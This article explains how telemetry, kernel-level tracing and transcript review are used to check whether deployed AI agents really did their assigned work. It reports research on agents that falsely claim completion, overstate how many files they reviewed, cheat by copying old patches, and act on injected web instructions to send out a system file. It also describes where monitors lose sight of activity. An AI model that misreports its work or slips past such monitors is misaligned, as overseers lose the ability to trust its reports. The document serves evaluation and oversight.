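# Behavioural telemetry for deployed AI agents as evidence of completed work

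## What agent telemetry records and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools that open files, run commands, query databases and send requests to other services. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes each tool call to the computer and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

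Telemetry means the records that software produces automatically while an agent runs, from the harness's log of messages and tool calls to the operating system's log of files and processes. Engineers collect it to debug failures, track costs and spot attacks. It is now also used as evidence that an agent did its assigned work.

Telemetry is needed because people seldom watch an agent work. They hand over a task and come back to a written report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real programming sessions against the underlying records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session from the same collection, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. When the user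 restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the agent's code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

Overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. Hollow completion is producing a result that looks finished, or passes its check, although the intended work was never done. Either failure can occur without the other, since an agent may accurately report an unfinished task or misdescribe one it finished.

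Researchers and practitioners disagree about which records to trust. Some favour logs that the operating system records outside the agent's software. Others use the harness's log, and others ignore the process and test the result. Sceptics expect any signal to become unreliable once agents benefit from producing it.

### One bug fix, seven layers of record

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug in a web application, run the test suite and report back. The bug, which Anthropic also uses to illustrate grading, lets anyone log in with an empty password. The run could leave evidence in seven places.

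| Layer | What it would show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent's account of the cause, the change and the test result | Whether the account is true |
| Tool-call log | Each call the harness passed on, such as an edit or the test command, with the output if the harness keeps it | What a command did once it had started |
| Reasoning | The model's stated grounds for the change | Whether those grounds produced the change |
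| Test process and exit code | A test program started, ran and ended with a number for pass or fail | Whether the tests cover the bug |
| File reads and writes | Which files the run opened and changed, including any test files | Whether the edit is correct |
| Network traffic | Connections made during the run, for example to download a package | Often, what the connection was for |
| Clean re-run elsewhere | Whether the changed code passes the tests on a fresh machine | How the agent arrived at the change |

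The transcript is the harness's log of messages, tool calls, tool results and, where kept, reasoning. A system-level record is a log of file, process and network events taken by the operating system or host. An end-state check, such as the clean re-run, tests the state of the world after the run, regardless of how it came about.

In practice, the layers are less complete than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual page on exporting records from its coding agent Claude Code, describes an export that is off by default. When enabled, it records each completed tool call's name, whether it succeeded, its duration and the sizes of its input and output. The developer's test run would appear as a successful shell command with its duration. The command itself appears only if a further setting is enabled, and even the fullest export redacts the model's extended thinking. OpenTelemetry's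 *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the shared industry format for such records, also makes message content opt-in and warns that it probably contains personal data. A company can therefore have telemetry for every agent it runs and still be unable to tell which tests any of them ran.

At the level of the operating system, the same job appears as system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, rather than as words. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translates a request much like the developer's, "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", into these calls. Processes open source files, start a compiler, then start Python to run tests. A log at this level records activity that the harness misses, since one shell command can start a chain of further processes. But it doesn't show why the agent acted, so an agent writing a data-analysis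 script looks just like a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

The exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is limited evidence of completed work, even though it seems the most objective item on the list. Under *Exit codes* in the documentation for pytest, a common Python test runner, 0 means that every test it collected passed, 1 that some failed, and 5 that it collected none. If no test tries an empty password, pytest can return 0 with the empty-password bug still in the code.

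In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information agents' reports omit. They asked a model 4,799 questions about 37 coding runs, varying how much of the record it could see. It scored 52.0% from the agents' reports, 73.6% from everything shown in the terminal and 92.7% from the full execution record. Even for 30 fixes that hidden tests had confirmed, it scored 34.8 points higher with the full record than with the reports. The questions came from the execution record, so the top score was bound to be high, and the study does not measure what that record failed to capture. Some of the information missing from the reports matters. One agent found that, under certain configurations, a password change could later cause a server error instead of logging the user out, but its reports did not convey the condition.

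### Four claims a record might support

People easily confuse four claims about an agent's run: that an action happened, that it was the right action, that the task is complete, and that the agent used legitimate methods. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next.

Telemetry is best at showing that an action happened. A process log, for example, shows whether the test program started. But invented actions seem to account for few of the wrong or unsupported claims that agents make. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated which actions took place or what they changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. The sample contains only errors that users noticed, so it would miss inventions that nobody checked. Still, a log that proves only that actions occurred would have settled few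 of these disputes.

Whether an action was right depends on the request, which the log of actions may not contain. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, and conventional monitoring may raise no alarm. The equivalent in the bug-fix job would be a sound edit to a login form that the application no longer uses.

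Whether a task is complete depends on the state of the world at a given time, so an agent can take correct steps without completing it. One agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user cared about had not changed. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) measures the same problem in 56 trials with a deadline, 23 of which ended in violation of the agreed terms. The agents reported success in 21 of those 23, and monitoring based on successful calls and green health checks passed 14. In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked the state at least once before reporting.

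Work with robots shows the same pattern, which suggests that it is not limited to code. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 70.9% of its own. In a subset of tasks, a fresh model recognised most of the false claims from only the final images that the agent had already received, so in those cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

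Legitimacy concerns how the agent reached its result. An agent may fix a bug correctly because it understood the problem or because it copied a patch from the project's version history, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Testing the finished code cannot distinguish the two. Reward hacking means raising a measured score by bypassing the intended task, and Kirgis and colleagues note that identifying it requires the full instructions and constraints as well as the log of what the agent did. Copying an old patch may be sensible at work even though it is cheating in an examination. The rules can also be at fault. Anthropic describes a model that failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution.

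An agent can reach a correct result after performing unsafe operations. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues planted errors in simulated workflows, such as changing the wrong customer's order, and let the agent repair the outcome after a failed final check. Repair raised the share of runs with a correct final state from 25% to 99%. The share that had avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because the agent had still altered the order even if it later restored it. The errors were artificial and the tasks few, but the same reasoning applies to any action with lasting effects.

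### What makes a signal hard to game

A signal is hard to game for a given claim if the agent cannot tamper with the recorder, faking the signal takes about as much effort as doing the work, and the signal bears on that claim.

An agent's final report can't prove that the work was completed, because the agent writes it and can make a false claim as easily as a true one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks whose results can be checked against a database. It reports that, among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were cases where the agent claimed to have completed the task but the database showed otherwise.

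A system-level log of file reads is much harder for the agent to tamper with, provided the recorder runs where the agent has no permission to change it. But the reads themselves prove little, because an agent can open every file in the login module in a fraction of a second without understanding any of them. The log is more useful when it shows that the agent never opened the faulty code, which is strong evidence that it didn't do the work.

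*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes building the first test into the harness, so that a task would count as complete when it passes a check that the working agent cannot write to. Completion would then no longer depend on the agent's own report. The check could still pass bad work, and the paper acknowledges that someone must measure how often it does.

In the bug-fix job, the strongest candidate for evidence of completeness is a clean re-run using tests that the agent has never seen. If the tests are thorough, fixing the bug is normally the easiest way to pass them. The same re-run is nearly worthless as evidence of legitimacy, because a copied patch passes as well as an original one. The file-read log is weak evidence of a fix, but it may be more useful for judging legitimacy, since it can show the agent opening the old patch. No single ranking of signals therefore holds for all four claims.

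### How far a signal should move belief

The three tests help in choosing a signal but do not tell anyone how much to believe it. That takes Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the work is genuine divided by the chance that it is hollow. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the signal appears after real work than after hollow completion:

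likelihood ratio = P(signal | genuine work) ÷ P(signal | hollow completion)

Suppose 80% of runs are genuine, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and a signal appears in 95% of genuine runs and 5% of hollow ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the posterior odds for a run that shows the signal are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, or about 99% confidence that it is genuine. Counting runs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 runs, 800 are genuine and 760 of those show the signal, while 200 are hollow and 10 of those show it. So 760 of the 770 runs that show the signal are genuine, or about 99%.

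The figures are illustrative, and the next table varies only one of them, the share of hollow runs that show the signal.

| Hollow runs showing the signal | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if the signal is present | Confidence if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 99% | 17% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 86% | 33% |
| 95% | 1 | 80% | 80% |

Genuine runs behave identically in all three rows. In the last row, hollow runs have come to show the signal as often as genuine ones, perhaps because training rewarded it, so an observer learns nothing from seeing it. A likelihood ratio therefore depends on the signal, the claim and the population of agents, and a value measured on last year's models may be wrong for this year's.

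Few values have been measured, and the published error rates cannot be used directly in the formula. The 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found does not estimate the rate of hollow completion, because it includes reports with a single miscount in otherwise sound work.

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent of one another, both among genuine runs and among hollow ones. In the bug-fix job, the tool-call entry for the test command, the process record and the exit code all come from one event. If each had a ratio of 19, multiplying them would turn odds of 4 to 1 into more than 27,000 to 1, even though the second and third signals add almost nothing to the first. A re-run on another machine with different tests adds more evidence, because it can fail where the original test run passed.

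## The case for system-level records of files, processes and network traffic

People who favour system-level records argue that software under observation should not write its own evidence. The harness that runs an agent also writes the agent's log, so a fault or change in the harness can affect both the run and the log. *Runtime Observability for AI Agents* (Hirschberg, 2026) ranks sources of evidence on this principle, with signals that the monitored software cannot reach, such as kernel observation and cloud audit logs, at the top and the logs an application writes about itself at the bottom. Hirschberg co-founded a company that sells security monitoring, but the principle doesn't depend on the product. *BenchShield* (2026) applies a similar principle to benchmarks, using evidence from the testing infrastructure to detect cheating.

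Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentSight, also argue that although agent software changes constantly, an agent's actions on a machine must pass through the kernel and its requests to a remote model must pass over the network. A monitor at those two boundaries keeps working when the harness changes. It also covers programs that a shell command starts, which the harness may never log.

### From a tool call to a kernel event

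To run the test suite in the bug-fix job, the model outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the command. The harness parses the text and starts a shell in a new process. The shell starts pytest, which opens the test files and the application's code. Starting a program or opening a file requires a system call, so the kernel handles each of these actions.

An eBPF probe is a small program that an administrator loads into the Linux kernel and attaches to an event, such as the start of a process or the end of a file write. Before accepting a probe, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use memory only in permitted ways, as *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Once attached, the probe runs every time the event occurs.

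*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which applies the technique to machine-learning models, describes the steps from probe to log. The probe packs each system call into a fixed-size record containing a code for the type of call, along with the call's arguments. Some arguments are only pointers to memory. For a network connection, the pointer will be useless after the probe finishes, so the probe has to copy the actual address and port before then. It puts the record in a buffer, and an ordinary program outside the kernel reads the buffer and writes the log.

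The monitor uses process ancestry to connect these records to the agent. Every process has a number and a parent. The monitor keeps a list that starts with the harness's process, and adds each new process whose parent is on the list. If the harness starts a shell and the shell starts pytest, the monitor attributes pytest to the agent. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the monitor also has to remove each process from the list when it ends. Otherwise it could attribute another program's work to the agent.

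For the bug-fix job, the log might contain the following events. The numbers are invented, and a real log would have many more rows.

| Time (s) | Process | Parent | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4100 (harness) | 3900 | Read | app/login.py |
| 41.2 | 4100 (harness) | 3900 | Write | app/login.py |
| 48.6 | 4121 (shell) | 4100 | Start | bash -c "pytest tests/" |
| 48.7 | 4122 (pytest) | 4121 | Start | pytest tests/ |
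| 49.1 | 4122 (pytest) | 4121 | Read | tests/test_login.py |
| 49.2 | 4122 (pytest) | 4121 | Read | app/login.py |
| 52.9 | 4122 (pytest) | 4121 | Exit | Code 0 |
| 60.3 | 4130 (git) | 4100 | Start | git commit |

The full trace shows that the tests started after the last edit, loaded the edited file and passed before the agent committed its change. This is better evidence than a line in the harness's log that a shell command succeeded. If pytest had never read app/login.py, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the tests had exercised the fix. The trace still doesn't show whether any test used an empty password.

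A computer can check the order of such events. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules like "run tests before committing" inside the kernel. One of its rules stops a commit unless the test command has exited with code 0 since the last change to a source file. Without that condition, an agent could run the tests, edit the code again and commit a version it hadn't tested.

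Coding agents do much of their work inside shell commands, where a log of tool names is least informative. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, using two models. Shell commands took 98.8% of tool time with one model and 80.6% with the other. Running tests took the largest share of shell time with both.

In the same measurements, peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between shell commands, depending on what they ran, so a heavy test suite may be visible in the machine's memory use. This is weak evidence, because peak memory also varied about twentyfold between tasks, and a small test suite could run with hardly any effect on memory.

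### How AgentSight links model responses to system calls

A log of system calls does not show why the agent took each action. AgentSight tries to capture those reasons by also recording the agent's conversation with the model. The conversation is encrypted in transit, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that the harness uses to encrypt and decrypt messages, where the text is still readable. Other probes record process starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from all processes except the agent and its descendants.

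AgentSight then uses three clues to match the two streams. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a 100 to 500 millisecond window after a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the system call. In the bug-fix job, a response containing "pytest tests/" would match a process launched with that command a fraction of a second later. A second language model reads the combined trace and writes an assessment. The matches are inferences, and they become less certain when two commands look alike or an action happens long after the request.

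Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three jobs with and without AgentSight. The monitor added 3.4% to the time needed to survey a code repository, 4.9% to a code-writing job and 0.4% to compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Bao, Liu and colleagues, who built a competing tool, measured AgentSight's overhead at 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar jobs (*AgentLoupe*, 2026).

Both sets of figures are imprecise, because agents' running times vary widely and the first set comes from only three runs per job and the second from five. In the *AgentCgroup* measurements, one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds on three attempts. Still, two groups found overheads below 5%, so slowdown is unlikely to be the main objection to this kind of monitoring.

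The evidence for AgentSight's usefulness consists of three case studies:

- **A hijacked agent.** An agent that was building a software project followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.
- **A stuck agent.** A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same faulty arguments. The trace showed constant activity and no progress, and the second model identified the repeated error as the cause.
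- **A team of six coding agents.** The trace contained 3,153 events even after merging. It showed agents holding each other up because they needed the same files.

The stuck agent is the closest of these to hollow completion, since anyone simply counting its actions would have thought it was working hard. But each example is a single demonstration. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises false alarms, and did not test whether it can tell finished from unfinished work.

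### How Agent-Warden follows work through files

Ancestry stops being useful when a process that the agent did not start carries on its work. Suppose a scheduled job picks up the corrected login code overnight and builds a new version of the application. The operating system's scheduler starts that job, so the agent's family tree does not include it. Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden for this situation. It records provenance, meaning the chain of processes and files through which something came about, by marking whatever the agent has influenced. Marks spread according to four rules:

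- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file, which keeps the mark if someone renames it.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked as well.

Cui and colleagues also state the rules as an equation. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for every process and file and a 1 for each that is marked. Each event has a table C, which contains a single 1 in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The marks after the event are

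τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication on zeros and ones, and ∨ means "or". If the marked harness writes to app/login.py, the product has a 1 only in the entry for that file. The "or" then adds this new mark to the existing ones. Under the rules, marks can therefore spread but never disappear. In practice, Agent-Warden updates only the entry that an event affects, without multiplying any matrices.

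The probes for reading, writing and renaming act only after the kernel returns success. This helps in judging whether work was completed, because a failed edit does not count as a change to the file.

To test Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write a temporary file and rename it. Another program on the same machine, which the agent had not started, later read the file. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, logged the agent's steps but could not connect them to the later read. Agent-Warden was tested with its two storage methods on two types of processor, with 30 runs of each combination, and it rebuilt the whole chain in every run. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

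Those 120 successes came from one chain of events that the researchers had designed in advance, so they show that the rules work reliably on that chain but not how often a mark spreads to unrelated work. Some over-marking is built into the rules. The fourth marks a parent even if it used none of its child's output, and a program may read a marked file without using the agent's contribution to it. A mark on the new version of the application would therefore show only that the agent's edit could have reached it, and someone would still have to check whether it did.

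Agent-Warden can also miss file activity. It does not cover some less common ways of reading and writing files, and its marks on files can vanish when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. It does not record prompts, so it can connect a file to an agent but not to a particular request.

AgentLoupe, a tool by Bao and colleagues, attempts that last step by giving each exchange with the model its own label and attaching the label to the files and network connections that follow from it. In one test, a scheduled job ran after the agent had exited, and AgentLoupe traced it back to the exchange that created it. The tool increased running time by up to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, so the tool's accuracy outside its two case studies is unknown.

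### What harness logs and tool-call monitors leave out

Harness telemetry is easier to interpret than a kernel log because it can include the user's prompt, the name of each tool and an identifier that ties a request to its result. But it covers a child process only if that process emits its own telemetry. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can pass a tracing identifier to the shell commands it runs, and any program that emits telemetry can use the identifier to join the trace. Claude Code does not pass on the settings for where to send that telemetry. An ordinary pytest run emits no telemetry, so its file reads would be missing from the trace. Even with content logging enabled, Claude Code's trace omits the output of tool calls that raise an error, which may be when a developer needs it most.

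Missing entries in a harness log are also hard to interpret. In its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic warns that exports fail silently by default and that killing the process destroys any unsent records. If the log has no entry for a test run, the agent may have skipped the tests or the network may have dropped the record.

Other tools intercept tool calls before they run. Prempti, an experimental project that the developers of the security monitor Falco introduced in May 2026, checks each declared call against a set of rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It runs on Linux, macOS and Windows without administrator rights, which makes it much easier to install than a kernel probe. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, acknowledges that if an agent writes, compiles and runs a program, Prempti records the commands that compile and start it, but nothing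 the program then does.

The tools differ most when an agent works through a script or leaves something for a later process to finish:

| Record | Programs that a script starts | A later job that reads the agent's file | The request behind the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's telemetry | Only if they emit their own telemetry | Absent | Yes, if enabled |
| Prempti | Absent | Absent | The tool call only |
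| AgentSight | Yes | Absent | Yes, by inference |
| Agent-Warden | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes, by label |

ActPlane provides the best measurement of this difference. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and had a language model generate 190 sequences of agent activity, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three methods that examine only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the methods did about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly, but ActPlane did better when the forbidden action happened inside a script or a subprocess.

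The size of that gap depends on how the researchers built the test. Two of its three kinds of violation were deliberately indirect, and nobody knows how common such cases are in ordinary work. ActPlane also wrongly blocked 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, mostly because the language model that translated the rules made them too broad. Three of AgentSight's four authors worked on ActPlane, so the result is not independent support for their approach. The test still shows that a monitor limited to tool calls can miss most of what happens at the system level.

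Some of the activity missing from harness logs comes from the harness itself rather than the agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) recorded Claude Code on a clean Windows machine using network traffic, the harness's own log and the operating system's record. In one run, 27 program starts appeared only in the operating system's record. Holmwood had deliberately triggered one of them. The harness itself had started the rest, including git commands, a check for other editors and agents, and queries to the Windows registry.

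In a simpler run, the harness logged only the model's command, while the operating system recorded a longer script that contained the command and also saved an extra file. Both findings support the claim that kernel records capture effects that the harness never logs. They also mean that an observer cannot assume that every process in the agent's process tree reflects a decision by the model.

### Volume, matching and purpose

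Kernel-level recording produces a lot of data. Holmwood's sessions produced about 900 process events each, although the agent made only one tool call. That count covers the whole machine but excludes file reads, which would have added many more events. Intrusion detectors, which search system logs for unusual behaviour, have the same problem with data volume over longer periods. *PIDSMaker* (2026) notes that graphs of the links between processes, files and connections can grow to millions of nodes and edges in production.

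Filtering by process ancestry removes most of this, but it also loses work passed to processes that don't descend from the agent's. Tracking files recovers that work but may attribute too much activity to the agent. There are no published error rates for the tools in this group that would let a buyer choose between the two methods.

Matching an event to a tool call is also difficult. Claude Code's network traffic and its own log share an identifier for each call, but the operating system doesn't record it. To join the records, Holmwood had to put a unique string in every command and search for it in the process log. Real tasks lack such markers, so AgentSight relies on timing and similar wording. The match would be easy for the bug-fix job, since few other programs would be running pytest on that folder, but much harder on a server where several agents run the same test suite at once.

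The method also depends on the platform. According to AgentSight's current documentation, its kernel probes need Linux and administrator rights. For Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, AgentSight reads the session files that the editor itself saves. It offers a similar fallback on Windows and macOS. In those cases, the user again relies on evidence written by the software under observation.

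System-level records capture little of the work an agent does on other computers. When the medical-appointment agent from the previous section cancels a booking, the kernel of its own machine records a connection to the clinic's service but nothing about the booking. ActPlane had this problem in a test on 361 workplace tasks, where some of the unsafe actions it failed to stop were uploads or database changes inside a separate service. System-level records are therefore much better suited to coding agents, which change files on the machine under observation, than to agents that work mainly through online services.

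The largest gap in system-level records is that they don't show the purpose of an event. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses a web browser as an example. The kernel can control which folders the browser writes to, but only the browser tracks which cookies belong to which site.

In the *ActPlane* study, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from agents' instruction files in 64 software projects. They found that operating system events could be used to check about 45% of the rules. Another 38% required inspecting the contents of files, and 17% concerned things like reasoning or style that leave no trace in the system.

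Checking 73.6% of the rules about events or file contents required knowledge of the project or the task. One example is "Run the full test suite before committing". A kernel log can prove that pytest ran on the folder tests/ and exited with code 0, but someone has to read the project's instructions to know whether that folder holds the full suite.

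## The case for reading transcripts of tool calls and reasoning

A transcript usually includes the user's request and the project's instructions, so a reader can ask whether running pytest on tests/ was what the user wanted, and whether the agent's report matches what its tools returned. People who favour transcripts accept that the harness writes them and that they don't record what happens inside a script. They argue that other evidence, including a test score, is hard to interpret without the context a transcript provides.

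### Why a score needs the runs behind it

Kirgis and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents. A company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score assumes that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to the company's work, and that the agent will do that work safely. A passing score cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because very different runs can earn the same score.

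Reading transcripts has exposed scores that were too high or too low. Some web agents, given factual questions to research, found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Transcripts also exposed a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Scores also don't measure how badly a run failed. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same score as one that deletes an entire branch of the project.

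Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy, using runs from 13 models. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, and read the transcripts to find out why. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent would complete on five attempts out of five. Across the models, it averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

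Part of that rise would have occurred even if the tasks were sound, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average. But the faults seem real. Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand, and 20 of their 25 are among the 24 that a team at Amazon had flagged separately.

The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score on the usual measure, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

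Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that better benchmarks would make transcripts unnecessary by arguing that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not be repeated if the test changes slightly. This reply is weaker for agents already at work, since a developer who wants one bug fixed is not trying to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere.

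The last objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators rely on LLM judges, language models that label transcripts using a written rubric, and these make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a given behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than acting well over thousands of steps. On τ-Bench Airline, their two judges found 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 and 9 sound ones. Judges with these error rates are useful for choosing what a person should read, but not for giving the final verdict.

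They therefore recommend choosing the question before reading anything, checking that the log is complete enough to answer it, and testing the rubric against human labels on runs not used to write it. The question determines which errors matter. For a rare event such as a deleted database, the rubric should above all avoid misses, because a person can easily dismiss a few false alarms. The last step is to compare the labels with the outcomes. If agents take a shortcut almost only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcut isn't inflating the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also begins with the purpose of the analysis, and its worked example uses transcripts from 40 security challenges to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

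### Checking a report claim by claim

A deployed agent's work usually comes with a final report but no score. To check the report against the transcript, a reader splits the report into separate claims and looks for the tool call and result that would support each one. The reader then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.

Suppose the agent in the bug-fix job reports that it fixed app/login.py, ran the full test suite afterwards with every test passing, reviewed every file in the login module, and found no other login route with the same fault. The details in this table are invented.

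| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It edited app/login.py | A successful edit of that file | The call and its result | Supported |
| It ran tests after the change | A test command later than the last edit | pytest tests/, in the right order | Supported |
| Every test passed | The output of that command | A summary with no failures | Supported |
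| It ran the full suite | The project's definition of the full suite | No definition | Undecidable |
| It reviewed every file in the module | Content from each of the 14 files | Content from nine | Contradicted |
| No other route has the fault | A check that covers every route | Checks of two routes | Undecidable |

A claim can be undecidable because the log is incomplete or because the claim goes beyond what the agent examined. An undecidable claim may well be true, so *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, gives each claim one label for whether the record supports it and another for whether it is true. An agent might state a company's revenue correctly without having looked it up, or accurately repeat a wrong figure from its source. The auditing agent works from a fixed list of claims and is not allowed to merge or delete any, so it cannot leave out the difficult ones.

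Evidence inside a transcript varies in quality because the agent writes some of it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that links every positive assertion to a place in the raw record. The method also separates what the agent produced, such as its reflections and tool inputs, from what the environment returned, such as tool outputs. The sentence "the tests now pass" is no better evidence for that claim in the agent's reasoning than in its final report. Reasoning is more useful as evidence of intent, since a plan to take a shortcut may appear there before the agent acts.

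An ordinary program can do some of this checking and will give the same answer every time. It can check whether a call exists, whether it succeeded, whether it came after another call, and whether a given line or number appears in a result. It can also establish that the agent never called a certain tool, but only if it searches every recorded call and not a shortened view of the log.

Other steps normally need a person or an LLM judge. Someone has to divide ordinary prose into claims, decide what evidence would settle each one, and interpret words such as "reviewed". *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a deterministic check with an LLM judge on questions about code repositories. The deterministic check costs almost nothing to run and lists the names in an answer that have no basis in the tool results. The LLM judge needs five model calls per question and returns only yes or no. But a check on names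 would pass an answer that mentions the right file and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### How often agents overstate a review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale test of what agents say about how much they read. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, each of which asks the agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which lines a reader would need to see to find each one.

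| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request that checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step in a proof |
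| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup that reports success while failing |

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The whole collection fitted in every proprietary model's context window, so lack of space does not explain why those models left files unread. The prompts contained no pressure to cheat and included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its review.

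To measure coverage, a program finds every line that occurs in only one file, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. A file counts as touched when one of its unique lines appears in a tool result the agent received. The line can appear in a search result, but a list of file names doesn't count. The rule is lenient, since a file of several hundred lines counts as touched even if the agent saw only one of them.

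Even by this rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the reports from those 774 runs with the measured coverage and sorted them into three groups:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
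| Missed files and claimed complete coverage | 409 | 35.9% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims complete coverage or does not mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one of the plainest cases, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all of them in full.

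An unreported gap is harder to detect than a false claim, because each statement in the report may be true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent never saw what was in 85 of the files. Checking each claim in the report would have found nothing false. The reader also has to compare the report with the assignment to notice what is missing.

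The 67.9% figure comes from a program, while the 80.4% figure depends on the judge. When Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a misleading report had made a false claim or only left something out, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4% figure. These results are good evidence that the judge is consistent, but they don't show that a person would agree with it.

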